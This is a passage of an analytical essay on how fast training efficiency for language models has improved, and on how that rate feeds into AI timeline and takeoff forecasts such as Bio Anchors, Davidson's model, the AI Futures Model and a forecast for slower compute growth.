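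*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and includes a direct test. The researchers trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens each. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. The size of the gain evidently depends on the design, since *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) illustrates its method with a 40% saving at 10^20 FLOP, a factor of only 1.7.

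Replacing the factor of 2 with 7 would raise the total gain from 3,360 to almost 12,000, with scale-dependent changes accounting for about 97% of it on a logarithmic scale. That would strengthen the paper's main claim, although Gundlach and colleagues consider the newer designs outside the period they study. The 0% in their example would also no longer hold, because mixture-of-experts models would keep improving relative to dense Transformers as compute grew. The rate would still depend on the choice of reference.

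None of these experiments measured post-training. A co-author of the paper told Byrnes that reinforcement learning and several newer techniques are important but fall outside the study, which ends in 2023. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which produced the recent reasoning models, is probably scale-dependent. A model has to succeed occasionally before a developer can reward it, and small models improve less before they reach a plateau. But nobody has published a curve that relates the gain from this kind of reinforcement learning to training compute.

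### The case for data

Gundlach and colleagues used the same training data throughout, so they could not test the main rival explanation, which is that better data caused the gains. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that this explains most recent gains. He says that Qwen3 performs far better than the older Llama 2 despite having practically the same architecture and training set-up. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble benchmark tasks. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure web content, such as old forum posts, but benchmarks don't test that knowledge.

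Millidge admits that he presents no detailed evidence, but he proposed an experiment that would train old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe, meaning an architecture and training method, and one public collection of text. They then trained models using different combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10^19 FLOP. The oldest pair was the GPT-2 recipe with OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit. The newest was the OLMo 2 recipe with UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered collection.

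The models were scored on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because prediction error is hard to compare between models trained on different texts. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain (1.51-fold per year) and the newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain (1.24-fold per year).

Patel and Han consider the gains from data and recipes mostly independent, since adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But multiplying the separate compute savings, 12-fold from data and 3.7-fold from recipes, overstates the total. It gives 44-fold, while changing both together cut compute by a factor of only 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined algorithms. Patel and Han's experiment still supports the view that data mattered more than recipes.

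The small scale of the experiments may exaggerate the contribution of better data. Small models can't absorb much text, so they benefit when developers remove poor text. Large models need more text than strict filtering leaves, and repeating a small dataset many times works less well than adding lower-quality text. Forethought cites a paper that claims developers with enough compute should not filter at all. Still, Gundlach and colleagues cite a study at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP that found a tenfold gain from its best dataset, although most web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

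Small experiments also miss much of the value of better training recipes. Many changes to architecture and training are meant to keep large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, which are rarely problems for a model trained with 10^19 FLOP. Patel and Han think the main contribution of this research was to make larger amounts of compute usable, which a measure of compute saved at a fixed small scale would miss.

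I expect the answer also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse on Patel and Han's English multiple-choice questions than models trained on the older OpenWebText.

 A collection that covers coding and law might well do better on tests of coding and law.

The choice of test also explains much of the disagreement between the two accounts. The 2024 study and Gundlach and colleagues both measured how well models predict text. As Byrnes points out, better training data helps only slightly with predicting a fixed collection of text. The later estimates by Scher and by Ho, Denain and colleagues use benchmark scores, which respond strongly to training data that resembles the test. Scale dependence is therefore the better explanation for the threefold rate up to 2023, while data probably explains more of the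 faster rates since then. However, Ho, Denain and colleagues still found rapid progress after excluding known distilled models, which fits the data account poorly because distillation is one source of better data.

### Byrnes's decomposition and the nanochat comparison

Byrnes divides progress in language models into five parts and quantifies only some of them. He acknowledges that he has never trained a language model.

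| Kind of change | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Architecture, optimizer | A large gain from the Transformer, then probably less than 10× since 2018 |
| Longer context | Attention methods that need less memory | Probably very important, no number |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | Large at first, but with a ceiling |
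| Data | Expert-written examples, filtering, distillation | Important, no general number |
| Changes he does not express as efficiency | Reasoning, learning from human feedback, handling images | No number |

A tenfold gain since 2018 is about 30% a year, close to the 24% that Patel and Han measured for recipes. A commenter objected to the last row because a small model with reasoning training can match a larger one without it, and the compute this saves is also an efficiency gain. The objection seems right for tasks that both models can do. Ho's tenfold estimate for early reasoning models uses the same kind of comparison.

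To check his account, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small training project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy puts the training cost at $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a roughly 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes reaches the same total by multiplying four factors: 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for optimisation and 8 for data.

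Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend. Byrnes offers the others as an example of how the numbers might work out, so the comparison shows that his account is possible but doesn't confirm the split. The comparison is also based on monetary cost. Leaving out hardware and optimisation, which lower the cost of each operation, gives a 40-fold gain in compute efficiency, or about 1.7 times a year. Patel and Han measured 1.57 times a year from a similar starting point, so Byrnes's split looks reasonable for models of this size.

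Byrnes uses the same categories to question a much higher estimate. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40% because a larger number of chips is harder to coordinate. If its engineers then bring the share back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold software gain, but a forecaster who has already counted the new chips at full value should not count that gain again. Published figures for large training runs show little lasting improvement in this share, which was 30% in 2019 and around 40% in 2024. But Amodei has access to internal results that Byrnes can't see.

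### If training compute stops growing

The explanations have different implications if training runs stop getting larger. If scale-dependent changes caused most of the gains, most of the measured progress would end when compute stopped growing, because a developer who stays at 10^22 FLOP already has the Transformer's full advantage at that scale.

Forethought illustrates this with figures from the earlier version of the Gundlach paper. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025, the efficiency gain over LSTMs would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, and efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven. Even the slower rate is too optimistic for a future compute freeze, because almost all of the 155-fold gain came from adopting the Transformer, which developers can do only once. The other changes measured in the paper's current version combine to a gain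 of about 2.7-fold, or 13% a year over the same eight years.

If data caused most of the gains, progress could continue for longer, since Patel and Han measured a gain of 1.51 times a year with compute held fixed. But most of their collections were selected from the same archive of web pages, and developers can filter a fixed archive only so far. After that they would need new material, such as synthetic text, examples written by experts or practice environments for reinforcement learning, none of which Patel and Han tested. Byrnes's optimisations would run out sooner, because no one can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

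Forethought also argues that progress during a freeze might be faster than past progress would lead us to expect, because some algorithms may only help in very large training runs. Researchers working at smaller scales would have missed them. If compute stopped growing at 10^27 FLOP, researchers could still search for algorithms that work well at that scale, and it is hard to estimate from past results how many exist. Josephson expects such discoveries to be valuable but hard to find and verify.

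Ho observes that capabilities improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale dependence does. Improvements in post-training could also be responsible.

Over three years at constant compute, a gain of 13% a year compounds to 1.4-fold. Patel and Han's combined rate for recipes and data compounds to 3.9-fold, and the usual rate of threefold a year compounds to 27-fold. A forecaster who assumes compute stops growing but keeps the threefold rate therefore needs another sevenfold gain from sources these experiments did not measure, such as post-training, synthetic data or undiscovered algorithms.

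## The Bio Anchors forecast of 2020

An error in the efficiency rate distorts a forecast more the further ahead it extends, and the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s extended more than thirty years. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), usually called Bio Anchors, estimated when developers would be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI). Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, pictured TAI at the time as a system that could do almost everything a person can do when working remotely, including scientific research.

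Forecasts based on compute predate Bio Anchors. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, based on how many operations per second the brain performs. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra instead looked at the compute needed for training, which she assumed would fall as methods improved.

### From a training requirement to a date

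The forecast starts by estimating how much compute it would take to train TAI with the methods of 2020. Cotra had no direct evidence for this number, so she spread her probability over several estimates based on biology. For some, she took a model that performs about as much computation as the human brain and used scaling laws to estimate how much data it would need. These estimates depend heavily on how long the model must run on each training example. Training takes far less compute if a few seconds are enough than if each example takes months. Another estimate counted all the computation that animal brains performed over the course of evolution.

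*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that the median requirement was about 10^35 FLOP. That is roughly twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Cotra also gave a 20% chance that 2020 techniques would not produce TAI with less than an astronomical amount of compute.

She then assumed that better methods would halve the requirement about every 2.5 years. Finally, she multiplied the compute a dollar buys by the dollars a developer would spend to forecast how much compute the largest training run could use. She expected the compute a dollar buys to double every 2.5 years. Spending on a single run would rise to about $200 billion and then grow by only 3% a year, according to Tom Davidson, who extended her model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy.

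The compute requirement falls over time while affordable compute rises, and TAI becomes affordable when the two meet. Because the requirement is a distribution, the result is a probability for each year. The essay *Biological Anchors*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the results as 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Cotra recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that her personal median was about 2050.

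### The efficiency rate and its source

Cotra wrote that she had done very little research on efficiency trends and had spent less time on them than on any other main input. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. They found that the compute needed to do this halved about every 16 months.

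Cotra also cited evidence that commercial software for mixed integer programs, a type of optimisation problem, had halved its solving time every 13 months over 21 years on fixed hardware. Grace's 2013 survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, though Cotra relied on a colleague's summary of it.

Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years implies a gain of 1.3 times a year, much slower than the 1.7 times in her main source. She reasoned that the studies covered narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which many researchers could work on directly. Nobody had trained TAI, so nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train it. That compute would fall only when improvements to other systems, such as image classifiers or language models, happened to carry over. TAI might also need separate progress in vision, language and motor control. Cotra admitted that the size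 of the adjustment was a matter of judgement and expected many readers to choose a different one.

Some of the available evidence pointed to a faster rate. A commenter on the *Two-year update* noted that Hernandez and Brown had also found faster gains for some Transformers and reinforcement-learning systems. These systems were closer to today's leading models than image classifiers were. Even so, the commenter had some sympathy for Cotra's caution.

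A simple illustration shows how much this choice matters. Suppose affordable compute is ten orders of magnitude below the requirement and grows fivefold a year, which is Epoch AI's recent estimate and faster than Cotra assumed. If r is the yearly efficiency gain, the gap closes after

years = 10 / (log₁₀ 5 + log₁₀ r)

With Cotra's halving every 2.5 years, this takes about 12 years. With the 16-month halving that Hernandez and Brown measured for image classifiers, it takes 10.8 years. If efficiency improves threefold a year, it takes 8.5 years, and if it improves tenfold, 5.9 years. Most of the difference between Cotra's rate and the threefold rate therefore comes from the image-classifier figure rather than from her adjustment to it.

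The efficiency rate matters more when compute grows slowly. If compute only doubled each year, the same gap would take 23.7 years to close at Cotra's efficiency rate and 12.9 years if efficiency improved threefold a year.

### How much of the error efficiency explains

By early 2026, most forecasts of human-level AI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) asked why Cotra's date was about twenty years too late. Transformative AI had not yet arrived, so he was comparing her forecast with newer forecasts.

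He answers that she was roughly right about spending and chip prices but badly wrong about efficiency, which improved about threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold she forecast. He argues that correcting this one input would have brought the forecast very close to current ones. He doesn't give a number of years, but the claim implies a shift of more than a decade.

Alexander puts the growth of effective compute at a factor of 3.6 a year in the forecast and 10.7 in reality. Dividing by the efficiency rates gives growth in training compute of about 2.8 times a year in the forecast and 3.6 times in reality. As a rough check, the table applies these rates to a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, assuming they stay constant.

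| Inputs | Growth of effective compute per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both as forecast | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| Only compute growth corrected | 4.7× | 17.9 |
| Only efficiency corrected | 8.3× | 13.1 |
| Both corrected | 10.7× | 11.7 |

Correcting efficiency alone shortens the forecast by 8.5 years, while correcting compute growth alone shortens it by 3.7. This supports Alexander's view that efficiency was the larger error. Efficiency accounts for about three quarters of the missing growth on a logarithmic scale, or about three fifths with Epoch AI's newer estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year.

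The first row gives a date of about 2042, ten years before the model's actual median. The table assumes constant rates, so it leaves out the slowdown that Cotra expected once spending reached $200 billion. It also leaves out her 20% chance that 2020 techniques would fail. With faster efficiency gains, the lines would have crossed before most of that slowdown, so the date in her full model would probably have moved earlier by more than 8.5 years. At her rate, the requirement falls about 7,000-fold in the 32 years from 2020 to 2052. If it fell threefold a year instead, it would drop that far in about eight years, so a shift of more than a decade is plausible.

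Alexander also cites a recalculation by John Crox, who got a date of 2030 by making two changes to Davidson's version of the model. Crox used Epoch AI's growth rates for efficiency and compute, and he cut the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The lower requirement had a larger effect than the new growth rates combined. It alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032, while the growth rates alone moved it to late 2034.

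Mistakes about the requirement seem to matter more than Alexander thinks. He argues that they matter little because the highest and lowest estimates cancel out and the whole gap is so large. But Davidson notes that raising the amount of thinking per example from ten seconds to a month can change the requirement by about five orders of magnitude. At the original forecast's growth rate, that takes nine years, slightly more than correcting efficiency saves in the table.

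Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used single values rather than distributions for efficiency and hardware trends, and that this made the model overconfident. Her distribution covered the training requirement, but the published probabilities did not reflect uncertainty about the efficiency rate. By Alexander's account, the model gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as the current median.

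### Cotra's own revisions

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for TAI from about 2050 to 2040. She raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and estimated a 15% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2050.

Most of her main reasons concerned the requirement. She now thought that AI able to automate most of machine-learning research would be enough, because it could quickly develop the remaining capabilities. Such a system might not need to learn entirely new skills as efficiently as people do, so developers could train it on shorter tasks. She also thought it more likely that scaling language models to roughly the size of the brain would be enough.

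Cotra's list did not include a faster measured rate of efficiency progress, although she expected higher investment and help from AI systems to speed up research. She also found that she had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At the growth rate in her original forecast, correcting that mistake makes the forecast less than two years earlier. A lower bar for TAI therefore accounts for much more of her ten-year revision than Alexander's explanation suggests.

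The Chinchilla rule, which researchers normally count as an efficiency gain, pushed Cotra towards a later date. She had assumed that the data needed to train a model grows as the model's size to the power of 0.8, whereas under the Chinchilla rule it grows in proportion to size. Because she had fixed her model's size by comparison with the brain, the rule implied that the model needed more data.

A commenter on the *Two-year update* objected that a better training method cannot make a capability more expensive, since developers could keep using the old method. Another reply pointed out that this depends on whether the forecaster holds the model's size or its performance fixed. A forecast of when a capability arrives should hold performance fixed, so the objection looks right. The weak point is the comparison with the brain, because it can make the forecast date later when methods improve.

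Cotra has since shortened her timelines further. She gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032, but for a milestone considerably weaker than TAI as she defined it in 2020.

### Whether gains on past tasks carry over

Cotra slowed the rate because Hernandez and Brown had measured catch-up progress on a result from 2012, while her forecast needed a rate for frontier progress, which nobody can measure directly. Newer measurements have the same limitation, including the threefold rate, which comes from how well language models up to 2023 predicted text.

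Alexander replies that progress on an old, easy task is slow because researchers have already found the simple improvements. He says that measured rates differ by as much as a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and that frontier AI is one of the hard ones. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues offer some support, because the Transformer's advantage over older networks was much larger at high levels of compute. A study that holds performance fixed at AlexNet's level would miss gains that appear only in large training runs.

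This is a good reason to reject Cotra's rate for language models, but it doesn't establish that the compute needed to train TAI has fallen by a factor of three each year. If developers chose much of their training data to resemble benchmark tasks, the measured gains may overstate progress in the ability to do research. If only half of the measured progress carried over, on a logarithmic scale, the rate would be 1.7 times a year instead of three, and the gap in the ten-orders illustration would close in 10.7 years instead of 8.5. This lower rate is almost the same as the one Hernandez and Brown found, so even a forecaster who shares Cotra's worry can reasonably use a faster rate than hers.

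### Davidson's model of research effort

In Cotra's forecast, efficiency improves at the same rate however many people work on it. Davidson's 2023 report made this rate depend on research effort. In his model, each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. He expected this spending to grow by about 25% a year once investors recognised the economic potential of AI. Efficiency would then grow by 25% × 1.25, or 31% a year, and double every 2.2 years.

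Human research alone therefore gives a rate only slightly faster than Cotra's. AI systems that take over part of the work increase the rate more. If they automate half of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and the rate of progress at least doubles in the short term. The remaining tasks and the shortage of compute for experiments limit the acceleration.

Davidson used the same distribution of training requirements as Cotra, but his median date was 2043, compared with 2053 for her model. He attributed about six years of the difference to help from earlier AI systems and about two to faster growth in spending. He based his estimate of past progress on her halving time of 2.5 years, which he called conservative because most measurements gave one to two years. He thought a faster assumption would bring his dates forward by two to five years. That shift is smaller than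 Alexander's argument implies, but even a halving every year is slower than a threefold annual gain.

The model also forecasts the length of takeoff, which Davidson defines as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that the second requires 10,000 times more effective compute than the first. In a simplified version without AI automation, effective compute grows by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts eight years. Efficiency gains contribute only 0.13 of those 0.5 orders of magnitude. If efficiency tripled each year, it would contribute 0.48, and takeoff would last less than five years. His full simulations, which include AI automation and uncertainty about the inputs, gave a median of about three years even with the slower efficiency growth.

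If efficiency triples each year, whether 1.25 is still the right value depends on how fast research inputs grow. Crox kept 1.25 and assumed that inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, because 2.4^1.25 is about 3. If inputs had instead grown by about 20% a year, Davidson's figure for the period before investment takes off, each doubling of research would have produced about 5.5 doublings of efficiency rather than 1.25. AI systems that add to research effort would then speed up progress far more than they do in Davidson's model.

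## Two recent forecasts: the AI Futures Model and a forecast for slower compute growth

Cotra and Davidson had to guess how much compute transformative AI would need, because the AI systems of their time were too weak to give much indication. Two forecasts from late 2025 start from test results instead. METR, a research organisation, times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Some forecasters prefer a stricter version that requires 80%. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months.

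The *AI Futures Model* (2025) extends this trend to predict when AI will take over coding, and later all research, at a leading AI company. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the same trend to estimate how much later AI would reach long time horizons if compute grew more slowly. The two forecasts describe software progress with nearly the same equation but put different inputs into it, so they give different estimates of how fast efficiency would improve in a slowdown.

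### From research to effective compute

The first milestone in the AI Futures Model is the Automated Coder, which the forecasters define as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. The model reaches this point through a loop. Human programmers and AI agents write the code for experiments. How many experiments the company can run depends on this coding labour and on the compute it sets aside for research, so extra programmers help less and less when chips are short. The model multiplies the rate of experiments by the company's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, to get research effort R. Efficiency S then grows according to

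dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

where β measures how much harder further gains become as efficiency rises. Higher efficiency raises effective compute, and as that grows, AI models take over more of the coding and their research taste improves. Both changes increase R.

The forecasters also have to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. They simulate past growth in effective compute and match it to METR's results to estimate how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon took. They then extend this trend to the time horizon they think an Automated Coder needs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, first set that horizon at three years with an 80% success rate. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he lowered it to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

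Because nobody knows which horizon is long enough, the AI Futures Project added two other methods in August 2026. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 today and at 20 for an Automated Coder, and thinks the excess over 1 doubles every five months. Growth in the excess from 1 to 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, until spring 2028. METR measured a range of uplifts with a top value of 1.2, in a study it considers biased downwards. If today's uplift were 1.2, reaching 20 at the same doubling rate would take 33 months.

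All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters find somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they concede they may still have favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

### The efficiency rate and the arrival date

Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, estimated the rate of software progress in May 2025, in notes for a revision of the *AI 2027* forecast. Measurements of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance mostly gave rates of 2.5 to 3.5 times a year on general tests, and more than 10 times in mathematics and coding. Comparisons of Alibaba's Qwen models at similar levels of compute gave about 4. He chose 4 as the overall rate, then increased its logarithm by a third to allow for scale-dependent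 gains, which raised the rate to about 6.3. At that rate, and with training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, software would supply 55% of the growth in effective compute.

The last step may count some gains twice. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain they could explain up to 2023 to scale-dependent changes, so an estimate based on large models already includes their effect. Lifland wrote that he was highly uncertain how big the adjustment should be. Another member of the team has since used a higher rate, with a median of 10 times a year from January 2023. That forecaster's regressions on Epoch AI's capability index had given rates from 8 to 30 times a year, depending on which models they included.

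Still, the difference between 6 and 10 affects the arrival date less than it would in Bio Anchors, because the AI Futures Model takes its compute requirement from a trend over time. If efficiency has been improving faster than the forecasters thought, effective compute also grew more during each past doubling of the time horizon, so each future doubling will require proportionally more effective compute. As long as growth stays steady, the faster growth and the larger requirement cancel exactly.

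They no longer cancel out when growth slows down or speeds up. In his notes, Lifland predicted that growth in training compute would fall from 4.5-fold to 1.55-fold a year between 2028 and 2031. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, that fall would slow the growth of effective compute by 41% on a logarithmic scale. If it improved tenfold a year, the slowdown would be only 28%, because compute would account for less of the total growth. A high rate of efficiency improvement also increases the effect of AI that helps with research. If such help doubled the pace of software progress, effective compute would at first grow 42% faster at the threefold rate and 60% faster at the tenfold rate. Both effects make the date earlier if efficiency is in fact improving quickly.

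The August update corrected a related mistake, the assumption that today's progress matched what human researchers would achieve without AI. If AI is already speeding up the work, effective compute has been growing faster than the forecasters thought, and each doubling of the time horizon has needed more of it than they thought. The old assumption therefore made the Automated Coder arrive too early in the model.

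Other assumptions move the date by several years. In his version of the model, Kokotajlo assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the one before, since AI that outperforms people on tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. When he changed only this assumption, to plain exponential growth, the forecast date for the Automated Coder moved back five years, to 2034. It was 2030 when he used exponential growth with the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months. METR (2026) warns that the model is highly sensitive to how sharply the trend bends upwards, and that there is little data on this.

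How a model treats research inputs also affects its forecast. With Lifland's median inputs, the new model put a similar milestone five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from AI assistance, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research. About one more year came from slower growth in compute and staff, and another from counting experiment compute as an input. The remaining year came from updated estimates, mostly of the time-horizon trend.

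### Latest dates and the length of takeoff

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They did so in large part because measured progress was faster. Both had estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, and they shortened this to 4 and 4.5 months. They relied partly on METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

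The August update moved the forecast dates slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast with that update, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. His version of the model gave 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought was too confident. A reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calculated that Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was less than two and a half years away.

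These dates are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude, for example, government intervention to slow it down. The forecasters made this condition explicit only in August, after finding that some of them had assumed it and that their earlier documentation implied the opposite. Anyone who expects regulation or voluntary pauses to slow the leading companies therefore has reason to expect later dates than these.

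The model measures takeoff as the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. With Lifland's inputs in December 2025, it gave a 26% chance of this taking less than a year and a 43% chance of it taking less than three. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI that improves and builds hardware.

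Once AI does all the coding, experiment compute limits how much more coding can add, so the fastest takeoffs depend on research taste. In the median case, if only taste were improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get shorter. The result depends on how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how much software progress a given research effort yields. The measured efficiency rate is relevant to the last of these, where a higher rate also suggests a faster takeoff.

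According to the AI Futures Project, the biggest reason Kokotajlo expects a faster takeoff than Lifland is that he thinks AI's research taste will improve faster. His central estimate for the slope of this improvement is 3, while Lifland raised his from 2.1 to 2.3 in an August update. The update also lengthened the modeled takeoff by including the time a company needs to train a new AI model with its improved methods.

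### Why slower compute growth would slow software progress

Whitfill and colleagues start with training compute C and efficiency A, whose product is effective compute. They argue that the time horizon Y has grown as a power of effective compute, with an exponent γ. The growth rates then add:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of A + growth of C)

For efficiency, they use an equation of the same form as the one in the AI Futures Model, with experiment compute E as the only input:

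dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments raise this rate, while past progress lowers it because the remaining ideas are harder to find. If experiment compute grows steadily, efficiency growth settles at the rate that keeps the ratio constant:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

At current rates, it gets halfway there within months. If training compute and experiment compute both grow at rate g, the two results combine into

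growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Since everything before g is constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Efficiency would keep improving, but at half the old rate on a logarithmic scale. If compute stopped growing, efficiency would keep improving for a while, but steadily more slowly.

This derivation requires γ to be constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it is constant because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. To check, they compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. For Llama, they had direct but less careful measurements of the time horizon, and they otherwise estimated it from benchmark scores. After they adjusted for models that used compute inefficiently, a single slope of 0.454 explained 95% of the variation within the groups. At that slope, ten times as much compute gives a horizon about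 2.8 times as long.

This evidence is limited, as the researchers acknowledge, because it comes from only two model families. The line also seems to flatten at the top. When they allowed for this flattening, slower compute growth delayed AI with a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. The delay is longer because, with flattening, harder tasks need even more compute, so more of the progress falls in the years of slow growth.

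Whitfill and colleagues used the same slope to calculate that efficiency had improved about 3.5-fold a year. A seven-month doubling and a slope of 0.454 mean that effective compute grew almost 14-fold a year, while training compute grew about 3.9-fold. On a logarithmic scale, software therefore accounts for about 48% of the growth in time horizons. The 95% interval for the efficiency improvement is about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. With the same compute growth, the software share would be between 33% and 73%.

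This uncertainty doesn't affect their forecast, because it doesn't use the efficiency rate. They divide past growth in the time horizon by past growth in compute and multiply the result by projected compute growth. The forecast would be the same if software supplied 73% of past progress, because all of that progress would still depend on growing experiment compute.

### The delay under OpenAI's compute projection

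As an illustration, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which the technology news outlet *The Information* had reported. They assumed that chip performance per dollar would keep improving at its past rate and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at the same rate as from 2029 to 2030. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

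In the forecast for slower compute growth, AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer because the 80% time horizon is shorter today, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown begins.

The delay applies only if compute growth slows, as the developer conference AI Engineer (2025) notes in its summary of a talk by Joel Becker, one of the researchers. Becker thought that power supply and other physical limits might be manageable through 2030. Money could matter more, since even the largest companies and states cannot keep raising their spending indefinitely.

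More recent results make the 2029 and 2033 dates look late. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an essay on the revised METR data, finds that the time horizon has doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024. At that pace, models would pass a one-month horizon in the first half of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins, so the four-year delay would disappear. They would reach a horizon of around six months by early 2028. A slowdown could still delay AI that handles projects lasting years.

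### Whether research labour can replace compute

In both models, slower growth in experiment compute slows software progress. In the AI Futures Model, a company can partly make up for this with better research taste and, to a lesser extent, more coding labour. AI supplies more of both as it improves. In the main model of Whitfill and colleagues, experiment compute is the only input, so adding human or AI researchers makes no difference. They chose this assumption partly for simplicity, and they say it rules out software-only acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up on fixed hardware.

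They also tried a version that includes staff, using an earlier estimate that labour accounts for about 67% of research input and experiment compute for the rest. If OpenAI's staff kept growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving compute growth would reduce time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Human staff therefore cannot compensate for much of the slowdown, because their numbers grow far more slowly than compute, but AI labour might grow much faster.

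To compare the assumptions, suppose compute growth drops at once from 4.5-fold to 1.55-fold a year, the rates in Lifland's notes. The table shows how long it would then take to make the progress that would have taken three years at the old pace. The last two rows use the formula that includes staff, and the fivefold growth in the last row is only an example.

| What happens to efficiency progress after the slowdown | Years for three years' worth of progress |
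|---|---|
| Continues at 3× a year | 5.1 |
| Continues at 6.3× a year | 4.4 |
| Continues at 10× a year | 4.2 |
| Depends only on experiment compute | 10.3 |
| Depends on compute and on staff growing 1.6× a year | 7.8 |
| Depends on compute and on human and AI labour growing 5× a year | 4.3 |

Replacing threefold gains with tenfold gains changes the forecast by less than a year, but making those gains depend on experiment compute adds more than five years. For a forecast that includes a compute slowdown, knowing what produces efficiency gains is therefore more important than knowing how large they have been.

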